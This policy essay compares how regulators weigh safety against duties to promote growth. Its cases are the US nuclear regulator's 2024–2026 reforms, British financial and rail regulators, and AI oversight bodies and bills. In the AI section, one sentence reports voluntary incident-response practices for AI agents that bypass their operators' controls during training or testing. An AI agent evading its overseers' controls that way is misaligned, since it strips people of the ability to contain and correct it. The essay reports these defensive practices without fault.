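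| Approval of MCAS | Delegation, lack of expertise, pressure to certify quickly | Little |

The promotion mandate is least likely to explain decisions that a later regulator repeated after its purpose had changed. The evidence that it influenced regulators is strongest for senior officials, who chose what to celebrate and defend in public. Moving safety to a separate agency changes who those officials are and what they can take credit for, but it doesn't give their staff the knowledge to challenge an oil company's well design or Boeing's software.

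## Regulators given a new duty to support growth or deployment

Since 2015, Britain and the United States have given some regulators new duties to consider economic growth or to avoid hindering a technology. Earlier reforms had removed duties of this kind. The clearest example among safety regulators is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), because Congress created it in the 1974 split to regulate nuclear power and not to promote it.

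### How the NRC's purpose changed

In 2022 the NRC's mission statement did not mention the benefits of nuclear power. Between July 2024 and May 2025, Congress, the NRC and President Trump each wrote documents that mentioned them.

| Text | Author | Main wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement, 2022 | NRC | License and regulate to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" |
| ADVANCE Act, July 2024 | Congress | Be efficient, and do not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits |
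| Mission statement, January 2025 | NRC | Protect the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology |
| Executive order, May 2025 | President | "Facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" |

The act requires only that the NRC avoid unnecessary limits, but the NRC's own wording is more favorable to nuclear power. In the new mission statement, included in the NRC's 2025 report to Congress, *Mission Alignment*, the agency protects health and safety "by enabling" safe use. The statement doesn't mention that refusing an unsafe reactor also protects people.

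The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) comes closer to a duty to promote. It requires the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of more nuclear power alongside safety, health and the environment. President Trump complained that the agency had tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the cost. He presented the new duty as one Congress had already ordered, which overstates what the clause requires. The order applies only as far as existing law allows, and lawyers already disagreed about whether that law lets the NRC count these benefits.

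### Whether the NRC may count benefits

In October 2024, Ezell and colleagues, the NRC's lawyers, advised that the act had not made the agency a promoter, partly because Congress had removed all mention of "the general welfare" from the bill. A July 2023 draft would have told the NRC to improve the general welfare, and the next version would have told it not to limit nuclear energy's potential to do so. Congress also required the new mission statement to be consistent with the 1974 law, and didn't change any of the findings the NRC must make before it grants a licence. Senator Tom Carper, one of the act's original sponsors, said the clause did not require the agency to do anything it wasn't already doing.

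The Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* draws the opposite conclusion from the statutes and the NRC's history, arguing that the agency has had both the authority and the duty to consider benefits to society since it opened, and has neglected them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives this view some support, because its opening section calls for atomic energy to make the greatest possible contribution to the general welfare, subject to defence and security.

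The NRC's lawyers have the better argument about individual licences. The law lists what the commissioners must find before they approve a reactor, and economic benefit isn't on the list. But the Breakthrough Institute's argument is stronger for the many decisions the law leaves open, such as how many reviewers to assign to an application or which old rules to revise first. The NRC could consider benefits in those decisions without accepting a more dangerous reactor.

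A commissioner who cited national security as a reason to find a reactor safe enough would have a weaker case. Burns, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Trump is Gutting the NRC. Nuclear Deployment Will Face the Consequences*, warned that political influence over safety requirements could violate the Atomic Energy Act and help opponents of nuclear power challenge licences in court. They work with Third Way, a think tank that wants many more reactors, and they feared that a careless attempt to speed up licensing would delay it.

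### Targets and deadlines

The NRC has also told its staff how to carry out the new mission. According to *Mission Alignment*, safety and security remain the agency's "North Star", and regulatory decisions must be free from outside influence. But staff should also work at a pace that suits society's needs, consider what can go right as well as what can go wrong, and accept mistakes as part of learning. The NRC planned to introduce new measures of timeliness and efficiency across its programmes in fiscal year 2026 and to revise employees' performance plans. Speed is easier to measure than care, so under the multitask model, these changes will probably affect staff more than the mission statement does.

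President Trump's order adds deadlines of 18 months for the NRC to decide on a new reactor and one year for it to decide on an application to keep an existing reactor running. Companies pay the NRC by the hour for reviews, so the order also calls for a cap on those fees. Once a review reached the cap, the NRC could not charge for further work. Researchers could check whether reactor licences bunch up just before the deadlines, as drug approvals did.

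The NRC has so far been willing to extend its deadlines. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency would take longer when a decision needed it and would not approve anything unsafe (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). In 2026 it extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee to June 2027. But Matthew Marzano, a commissioner who used to operate reactors, was less comfortable with the pace of the wider reforms. He warned at the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that schedule pressure might start to drive outcomes, and that people make more errors when an organisation pushes them to do complicated work faster.

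### Which rules were final by December 2026

The order gave the NRC 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to revise all its regulations. The agency did not finish in time. By May the NRC (2026) had completed 5 of 27 planned rulemakings and proposed 7 more, and in September Nieh expected the work to continue well into 2027. Even so, an NRC official quoted in Nuclear News' *Nuclear EOs* (2026) said the agency had 33 rulemakings under way, compared with a usual workload of three to six a year, and would finish in about two years what normally took five to seven.

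The most important rules had reached these stages by early December:

| Subject | Stage | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced reactors (Part 53) | Final, March 2026 | A new, more flexible route to a licence |
| Reactors already tested by other departments | Final, October 2026 | Companies can reuse earlier test data |
| Legal challenges to licences | Final, November 2026 | Deadlines for hearings and decisions |
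| Outside safety advisers | Final unless significant objections arrive by 17 December | Fewer reviews |
| Radiation protection | Proposed, July 2026 | No duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable |
| Reactor licensing and siting | Proposed, July 2026 | 17 sets of changes in one rule |

Some of the new rules were already in progress before the order, so counting them all exaggerates its effect. Congress had asked for the advanced-reactor route in 2019. In April 2026, the NRC also expanded the list of routine decisions that need no environmental assessment, but it had proposed that change in 2024, according to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026).

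The NRC dropped two proposals from its final rule on legal challenges, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). One would have limited who could represent objectors without a lawyer, and the other would have made people argue the substance of their objections before the NRC decided whether to hear them. Critics of the rule on test data feared that the NRC would simply accept the conclusions of the Energy and Defense Departments, which sponsor the reactors. In response, the NRC added a passage confirming that its safety standards had not changed, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported. Public comments therefore had some effect, though the added passage doesn't show how hard reviewers will question data from another department.

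The proposal on radiation is the best evidence that the NRC has kept some independence. The agency uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. President Trump's order called the model unscientific and told the NRC to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC did so and concluded that the evidence did not support treating any dose as completely safe, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). This conclusion was also legally safer, because the NRC had defended the model in a review that ended in 2021 and little new evidence had appeared since.

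But the NRC proposed to abolish the requirement that operators keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the legal limits, and to replace it with a graded system in which the precautions depend on the size of the dose. The proposal would also let operators average some workers' doses over several years and, in certain circumstances, apply for higher dose limits for the public.

A regulator could consistently keep the linear model and drop the requirement, because the model predicts a small harm from a small dose but doesn't determine how much to spend on avoiding it. Suppose a plant could spend $1 million to cut the doses of 1,000 workers by one millisievert each, about a third of what an American receives from natural sources in a year. Under a common estimate of five deaths for every 100 sieverts of combined exposure, this would prevent 0.05 deaths, so each death prevented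 would cost $20 million.

Experts who support nuclear power disagree about the change. Longstreth and colleagues report that scientists at the Idaho National Laboratory recommended removing the requirement below a higher annual limit, while Katy Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, wanted the NRC to wait for more long-term health studies. The industry's main association wanted to keep the requirement for existing plants and drop it for new ones.

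The NRC is also narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The committee is made up of outside experts, and in 1956 the old Atomic Energy Commission overruled its doubts about the Fermi 1 reactor. *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) describes a rule under which the committee will no longer automatically review applications to renew licences, or report every three years on the NRC's safety research. It will also lose the power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days.

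The committee's chairman supports the change, and there is a reasonable case for it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit group, interviewed regulators and committee members and concluded that the committee's reviews were valuable for new designs but generally not useful for familiar ones. However, the NRC expects to save only about $390,000 a year, which is too little to justify losing a second opinion. The power to recommend rules matters most when the NRC has overlooked something, as it had with small faults and human error before Three Mile Island.

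### Faster licences, and when they began

Licensing has clearly become faster:

- The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's advanced reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months early and 11 per cent under budget.
- It renewed the Robinson plant's licence in less than 12 months, its fastest renewal ever.
- It approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, in 14 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026).
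- In early data, reviews of applications to increase the power of existing reactors took 47 per cent less time.

Nieh and his colleagues give much of the credit to the new mission. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that the recent improvement came directly from the mission statement, which had given staff a more "enabling" outlook. He has criticised the timetable in the later executive order, which makes his support for the mission statement somewhat more credible, but he also helped to write the statement.

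The dates fit an earlier cause at least as well. By February 2025, TerraPower's review was already months ahead of schedule, and in November 2024 the NRC had approved a second test reactor for another company, Kairos Power, less than a year after the first, according to Burns and colleagues. Both events came before the executive order, and the Kairos approval also came before the new mission statement. TerraPower's chief executive said he had started to see progress four or five years earlier. The new mission and the order may have helped sustain the improvement, but they can't have started it.

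The NRC has also had an unusually easy workload for new reactors. Crowell said the agency was meeting its ambitious schedules largely because it was reviewing one application at a time. In 2024, the NRC expected 25 applications for small and advanced reactors by 2029. Reviewing several unfamiliar designs at once will be a better test of the reforms.

### A smaller staff

The NRC had 2,957 employees in July 2024 and 2,477 in June 2026, a fall of 16 per cent. Most of those who left retired voluntarily, according to *Nuclear Power*, a GAO audit published in September 2026. Freedom Bunker uses the audit to argue that there was no purge, since the NRC dismissed only four people. That is true of formal dismissals, but people can also retire because they dislike what is happening to their agency. Burns and colleagues cited reports that senior officials, including the executive director for operations,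 had been pushed out.

Crowell's greatest worry was that the NRC was losing its most experienced people and replacing them with interns and fellows. The ADVANCE Act should have helped, because it let the NRC hire experts directly, pay them more and award bonuses. The GAO found that by July 2026 the NRC had given $335,000 in bonuses to 18 employees but had not used the other two powers. In the law's first two years, the agency used the efficiency provisions extensively but hardly used those on staffing.

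Supporters reply that the NRC needs fewer people because it has stopped doing work that adds little to safety. Officials told the auditors that new methods could eventually reduce the number of posts it needs by about 300. Most of the people the auditors interviewed weren't worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety, according to Freedom Bunker, which favours the reforms. But the auditors thought it was too soon to tell whether the new methods had made up for the staff losses.

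Reviewers' inexperience could be especially harmful now. Longstreth and colleagues point out that many of the new reactor companies are start-ups, most of which will probably fail. A company that will go bankrupt unless it soon demonstrates a working reactor has good reason to take risks that an established utility would avoid.

### Control from the White House

The NRC received its new purpose as it lost much of its independence from the president. Three weeks after issuing the order, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, the commissioner who had argued that the clause in the ADVANCE Act was much weaker than a duty to promote. According to Longstreth and colleagues, showing draft rules to the public and the industry before formally proposing them had helped the NRC catch mistakes early, but the new White House review of rules ended this practice.

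A three-member steering committee manages the rulemakings that the order requires. Two members are senior NRC officials, and the third is on loan from elsewhere in the government. One member was a lawyer who came to the NRC with the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, and later became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy. In May 2026 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked who the committee reported to and suggested it was acting as a shadow commission. Nieh denied this, saying that the committee only coordinated the project and that the commissioners made every decision. But he confirmed that no commissioner attended its meetings.

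The commissioners have also stopped publishing their votes on proposed rules, which showed whether a commissioner had opposed a rule and why. Patrick White of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that supports nuclear power, said he trusted the NRC to do good work but would like to be able to verify it, according to Nuclear News. Without the published votes, it is much harder to tell whether the NRC relaxed a rule because its engineers thought it unnecessary or because the White House wanted more reactors.

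Nieh rejects the claim that the NRC has lost its independence. He told Murphy that the agency follows the administration's general policies, like every other executive agency, but makes its own regulatory decisions. The radiation proposal partly supports Nieh. But a commissioner who disagrees with the president now knows that he can be dismissed, and this would affect decisions even if the NRC had kept its old mission statement.

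### Early numbers and later accidents

None of this evidence shows whether American reactors have become safer or more dangerous. The reactors the NRC recently approved for construction are not yet running, and serious accidents at existing plants are too rare to reveal a change within a few years.

Smaller problems are more common, so the NRC could track equipment failures, unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. But the reforms also affect some of these figures. The NRC has cut about $9 million and 40 full-time posts from its oversight of existing plants. If inspectors spend less time at a plant, they will probably report fewer violations even if it is no safer. Unplanned shutdowns and doses are better measures because they depend much less on inspections.

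In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the NRC for figures from before the reforms to compare with later results. They also asked what kind of deterioration would lead the NRC to restore a rule it had removed. This is a useful question to ask any regulator with a new growth duty, because an agency that chooses its warning signs in advance will find it harder to dismiss them later.

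### Growth as a secondary objective in British finance

The FCA received its secondary growth objective in August 2023. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that makes sure banks and insurers can survive losses, received a similar one at the same time. Both had to publish a report for Parliament on how they had pursued the objective in each of its first two years.

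They have loosened several rules since then:

- In July 2024 the FCA simplified the rules for companies that sell shares in London. Shareholders no longer have to approve some of the largest deals. The FCA openly said that the new rules allowed more risk.
- In January 2025 the PRA delayed new international rules on bank capital until 2027, partly because it was unclear what the United States would do.
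- In October 2025 the PRA cut the time that senior bankers must wait for the whole of their bonuses from eight years to four.

The FCA also dropped a 2024 proposal to name more of the firms it was investigating before it had proved any wrongdoing. It did so in March 2025, after objections from the industry, ministers and a House of Lords committee. But it has kept other restrictions. When it let ordinary investors buy exchange-traded notes that follow the price of cryptocurrencies in October 2025, it kept its ban on selling them riskier crypto derivatives.

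It is hard to know how many of these changes the objective caused. The best-known relaxation of the period was the end of the cap on bankers' bonuses in October 2023, which the government had announced a year earlier, before the objective existed. Ministers also pressed the regulators in speeches and letters to take more risks. The objective probably made it easier for the regulators to agree, because it gave them a legal reason to cite.

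In June 2025 the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee reported on the objective's first two years. It welcomed some reforms but thought slow decisions, uncertainty about the rules and a culture of risk aversion were still holding firms back. It also called for an independent comparison of compliance costs in Britain and other countries. These findings fit Biber's prediction that agencies neglect their secondary goals. But most of the committee's evidence was about the costs of regulation, which firms notice at once, while the effects of weaker rules may not appear until the next financial crisis.

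The rules on bankers' bonuses illustrate the delay. Regulators make bankers wait for part of their bonuses because a bad loan can look profitable for years, and a bank can cancel an unpaid bonus more easily than it can recover a paid one. If the new four-year wait is too short, nobody will find out until loans made under the new rule start to fail. Until then, the change will look like a success because banks can recruit more easily.

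Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, had to consider the country's competitive position when it regulated. In its 2011 report on the collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland, it described sustained political pressure to be "light touch" and to keep London competitive. Parliament left competitiveness out of the regulators' duties when it replaced the authority after the crisis, and restored it in a stronger form a decade later. The earlier duty gave politicians a legal basis for asking supervisors to go easy on banks during a boom, though it can't have been the main cause of the crisis, since banks also failed in countries whose regulators had no such duty.

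### A weaker duty for other British regulators

The Deregulation Act 2015 contains a more general growth duty. Since 2017, it has required more than 50 British regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". In 2024 the government extended the duty to the regulators of energy, water and communications.

A regulator that must "have regard" to growth has to consider it, but may decide that something else matters more. Under the act, regulators should also intervene only when needed and proportionately, which makes the duty similar to a no-unnecessary-limit clause. The official guidance does not allow regulators to pursue growth at the expense of necessary protections.

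Deaths at work are common enough to count, so the HSE's record allows a rough test of whether the duty harmed safety. Between about 110 and 150 workers a year have died in accidents in Great Britain since the duty began, much as in the years just before it. A large increase would have been visible, so the duty probably did not seriously damage everyday safety at work. It may also have had very little effect, since the HSE already had to consider whether precautions were reasonably practicable. The figures can't be used to judge the duty's effect on rare disasters, such as an explosion at a chemical plant.

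Ministers have found more direct ways to influence regulators than creating new statutory duties. In January 2025 they replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority because they wanted it to focus more on growth, and in March they promised to cut the administrative cost of regulation by a quarter.

### Rail safety inside an economic regulator

In April 2006 Britain moved rail safety from the HSE to the Office of Rail Regulation, now the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). The ORR already decided how much money the track owner needed and which train companies could use the tracks. Its economic duties include promoting the railway's use and efficiency. The government argued that one body should consider safety, performance and cost together, while unions feared that cost would come first.

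Railway accidents became much rarer after the transfer. Between 1997 and 2004, six major accidents killed 66 people, all while the HSE was responsible for safety. A derailment at Grayrigg, in north-west England, killed one passenger in February 2007, less than a year after the transfer. No other passenger died in a train crash or derailment on the main network until August 2020, when a train hit debris from a landslip near Stonehaven in Scotland.

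Most of the credit belongs to changes made before the transfer. By early 2004 the railway had installed equipment that automatically brakes a train if it passes a red signal, and by the end of 2005 train companies had withdrawn almost all of their old carriages, which crumpled easily in a crash. Regulations from 1999, when the HSE was still in charge, required both changes. A new company also took over the tracks in 2002 and brought maintenance back in-house. But the record is good evidence that one agency can handle both safety and economic regulation without causing more accidents.

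It is much weaker evidence about a duty to promote, because the Railways Act 1993, as amended for the transfer, excludes the ORR's safety functions from its economic duties. An ORR inspector who finds a dangerous junction enforces the same health and safety law that the HSE did, and has no duty under the Railways Act to consider whether closing the line would reduce passenger numbers. The ORR must, however, consider safety when it makes economic decisions.

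This arrangement keeps some of the benefits of combining the two jobs. When the ORR set the budget of Network Rail, the track owner, for 2014 to 2019, it reserved about £100 million for closing or improving level crossings, where trains can hit cars and pedestrians. A separate safety regulator could have demanded the improvements but not funded them. The ORR has also acted against the company whose budget it sets. It prosecuted Network Rail over the Grayrigg derailment, for which the company was fined £4 million in 2012, and ordered it to protect track workers better after a train killed two of them in 2019.

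The same managers still oversee both kinds of work, so the legal boundary can't remove every conflict. If the ORR sets too low a budget and maintenance suffers, its own inspectors may have to criticise that decision. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill that would transfer many of the ORR's decisions about track access to a new public company, Great British Railways, while leaving safety enforcement with the ORR.

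## What the mandates of AI bodies say about safety and promotion

Most of the bodies that governments have set up for frontier AI since 2023 test models and publish guidance but cannot impose restrictive rules. Their purposes still matter because legislators who want a regulator may give new powers to an existing office. One US draft from 2026 would have given a testing centre such powers and also the job of speeding up AI adoption.

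### The European Commission's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the widest powers of any existing AI body. It helps to enforce the EU's AI Act of 2024, which aims to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The act ranks neither aim above the other.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

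The same office supports European AI research and start-ups. The Commission set it up in 2024 with separate units for safety, regulation and innovation, all under one director, a very mild form of separation.

The act's procedure for withdrawing a model does not require officials to estimate what Europeans would lose without it. But under the EU treaties, EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary" to achieve its objectives, and EU courts also ask whether a measure's disadvantages are out of proportion to its aims. A developer could therefore raise lost benefits in court, even if the office had never estimated them.

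### South Korea, Japan and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also combines the two aims. Its stated purposes include protecting people's rights and dignity and strengthening national competitiveness. Under the act, the Ministry of Science and ICT both supports AI research and data centres and enforces the safety rules. It can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised to wait at least a year before fining anyone.

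The Korean act also provides for a safety institute with the narrow purpose of protecting people's lives and property from the risks of AI. The institute does research and testing, but it has no power over companies and cannot punish anyone. The ministry that has that power must also build up the industry.

Japan's AI law of 2025 is mainly about promotion. It aims to improve people's lives and develop the economy through AI, and it created a headquarters in the Cabinet, led by the prime minister, to write a national plan. The law mentions dangers such as crime and leaks of personal data. The government can investigate misuse and offer guidance, but the law sets no fines. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is older than the law, writes guides to testing.

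British ministers set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". That purpose concerns understanding risk and doesn't include growth. But the institute has no statutory basis, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the industry. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and concentrated its work on crime and national security, without needing a vote in Parliament.

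If Parliament creates the separate AI regulator that its business committee wants, it will have to choose that regulator's purposes from scratch. Ministers could later add the regulator by order to the list of those that must have regard to economic growth.

### The American testing centre

Congress has never formally authorised the US testing centre, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports, so its purposes come mostly from Commerce Department announcements. The centre opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its current name, after the president ordered agencies to write "super intelligence"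 instead of "artificial intelligence".

The 2025 announcement changed the centre's tasks as well as its name. The department made it industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI, and asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The department also asked it to evaluate risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The commercial launch office has a similar mix of tasks, but it can refuse a licence, and the AI centre has no such power.

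The centre's current name doesn't describe its work well. It recently published, with two security agencies, ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. One practice is for developers to confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work.

The centre has also lacked steady leadership. According to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a director hired in April lasted only days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Because no statute sets the centre's purposes, any commerce secretary can rewrite them with another announcement.

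### US reviews before release

The federal government also reviews some models before release, under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order directs agencies to design a framework in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

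On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use in testing or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests concern models' ability to hack computers. The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

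The reviews are less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as de facto licensing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

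Nobody outside the process knows how officials weigh the downsides of delay. The 30-day limit reduces them somewhat, and if a developer would have spent that month on its own tests anyway, the public may lose nothing. But the government has published no rule that requires officials to estimate what users lose during a delay or to explain why the delay was worthwhile.

The law on export controls comes closest to such a rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it US policy to use these controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only to the extent necessary. This combines a duty to consider costs with something like a no-unnecessary-limit clause. But Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review, so outsiders are unlikely to find out whether officials considered the economy before they acted against Anthropic.

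Secrecy also affects whose losses officials hear about. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that big companies have read the framework but most open-source developers have not. A coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish it. Large developers can complain that a particular test is slow or pointless, but small developers and the people who would have used their models can't object to a test they have never seen.

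Alongside the reviews, the White House has an AI accord with leading companies that relies on the companies' own controls. On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones that CNA lists concerns what is lost by delaying a release.

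### A House draft that would speed up adoption

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have given the testing centre a legal basis for three years and authorised $100 million a year, ten times its current budget.

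The draft lists five purposes for the centre and doesn't rank them. One is to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption of artificial intelligence systems", and another is to "measure and mitigate national security risks". The word "secure" suggests that the centre would have no duty to promote a dangerous product. But the draft leaves officials to decide how secure a system must be before they promote it.

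Several of the centre's tasks would have promoted AI. In a yearly report to Congress, it would have described bottlenecks in AI development that might justify new laws or deregulation. It would also have looked for techniques to advance AI development. For safety, it would have licensed private organisations to audit developers and referred problems to the Attorney General, but it could not itself have stopped a model.

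The draft would also have banned every level of government from regulating an activity using information that a company gave the centre about it. A company might share more with this protection. But the ban fits badly with the centre's other job of reading audits and passing on violations, and the draft doesn't explain how to reconcile them.

### The FRONTIER Act's benefit test

The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July. The rules on catastrophic risk went into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

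The FRONTIER Act has no purpose clause and no duty to promote AI. It gives the job of licensing auditors to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. In a press release, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promised both protection from catastrophic risk and continued American leadership, but the release doesn't bind a regulator.

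Under the bill, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack by an AI acting alone.

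This test makes a safety review count lost benefits without requiring anyone to promote an industry. But it compares total benefits with total risk, not the cost of one more safeguard with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a model is likely to bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. The model passes, so the test doesn't require a further safeguard, even one that would cost $100 million and cut the expected loss by $5 billion.

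The test also allows more risk from a model with larger benefits, which gives developers a reason to forecast large benefits. The bill sets no method for checking those forecasts and leaves open whether a developer's own profits count as benefits.

Verifiers would face pressure to be both strict and lenient. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified has inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The bill does not list demanding too much as a ground for revocation. However, the developer chooses the verifier, and the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A developer could face fines for denying a verifier access or failing to answer its recommendations, but the section on verifiers sets no fine for failing to carry them out.

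The bill gives the Commerce Secretary a separate emergency power to suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding of danger. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to show that the evidence supports the order.

The emergency power doesn't call for weighing the danger against benefits. A court might well conclude that benefits are irrelevant to the finding of danger, because the bill mentions them in the test for verifiers but not here. The Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act in the same way where it doesn't mention costs. But the Secretary "may" issue an order and doesn't have to, so lost benefits could still influence whether to issue one.

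If the bill became law, no federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some of the informal interventions of 2026, but not those made for other reasons.

The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds of computing power and money that bring developers under the law, but could not lower them. As developers learn to train powerful models with less computing power, some dangerous models might fall outside the law, and the Under Secretary would need Congress to extend the law to cover them.

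The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. That month, Obernolte told a conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the original draft could be ready for a floor vote in December. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the AI bills described here. Any that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

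### Mandatory review, or a new department

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require the models it covers to be reviewed before release. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying a model.

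If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, as American drug companies could until 1962. The rule protects the public from losing a useful model because of a slow official. But an understaffed agency could also let a dangerous model through without deciding it was safe.

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which includes AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy them. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

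The report describes no duty for the department to promote AI or to estimate what the public would lose during the pause. The sponsors have in effect made that judgement themselves by deciding that the danger justifies a pause. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### Proposals from companies and campaigners

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. The new body would test models for up to 30 days before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to take part to deploy their models in the United States. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) lists five questions the proposal leaves open, including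 who would guarantee the body's independence and its access to models, but none about what the public loses while a model's release is delayed.

A close copy of FINRA would partly answer that question. The securities laws bar FINRA's rules from burdening competition more than is necessary or appropriate for the laws' purposes, a no-unnecessary-limit clause for competition. When the commission reviews those rules, it must often consider whether they promote efficiency, competition and capital formation as well as whether they protect investors. An AI body would have such duties only if Congress copied these parts of FINRA's law along with its funding.

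ARI's blueprint is much stricter. A federal regulator, possibly in the Commerce Department, would set minimum safety standards for a few large developers. It could relax a technical requirement if safety science improved, but it could never accept a smaller margin of safety than in the previous cycle. If the regulator found that a margin was far wider than necessary, the public would have to bear the burden until Congress changed the law or the scheme expired after nine years.

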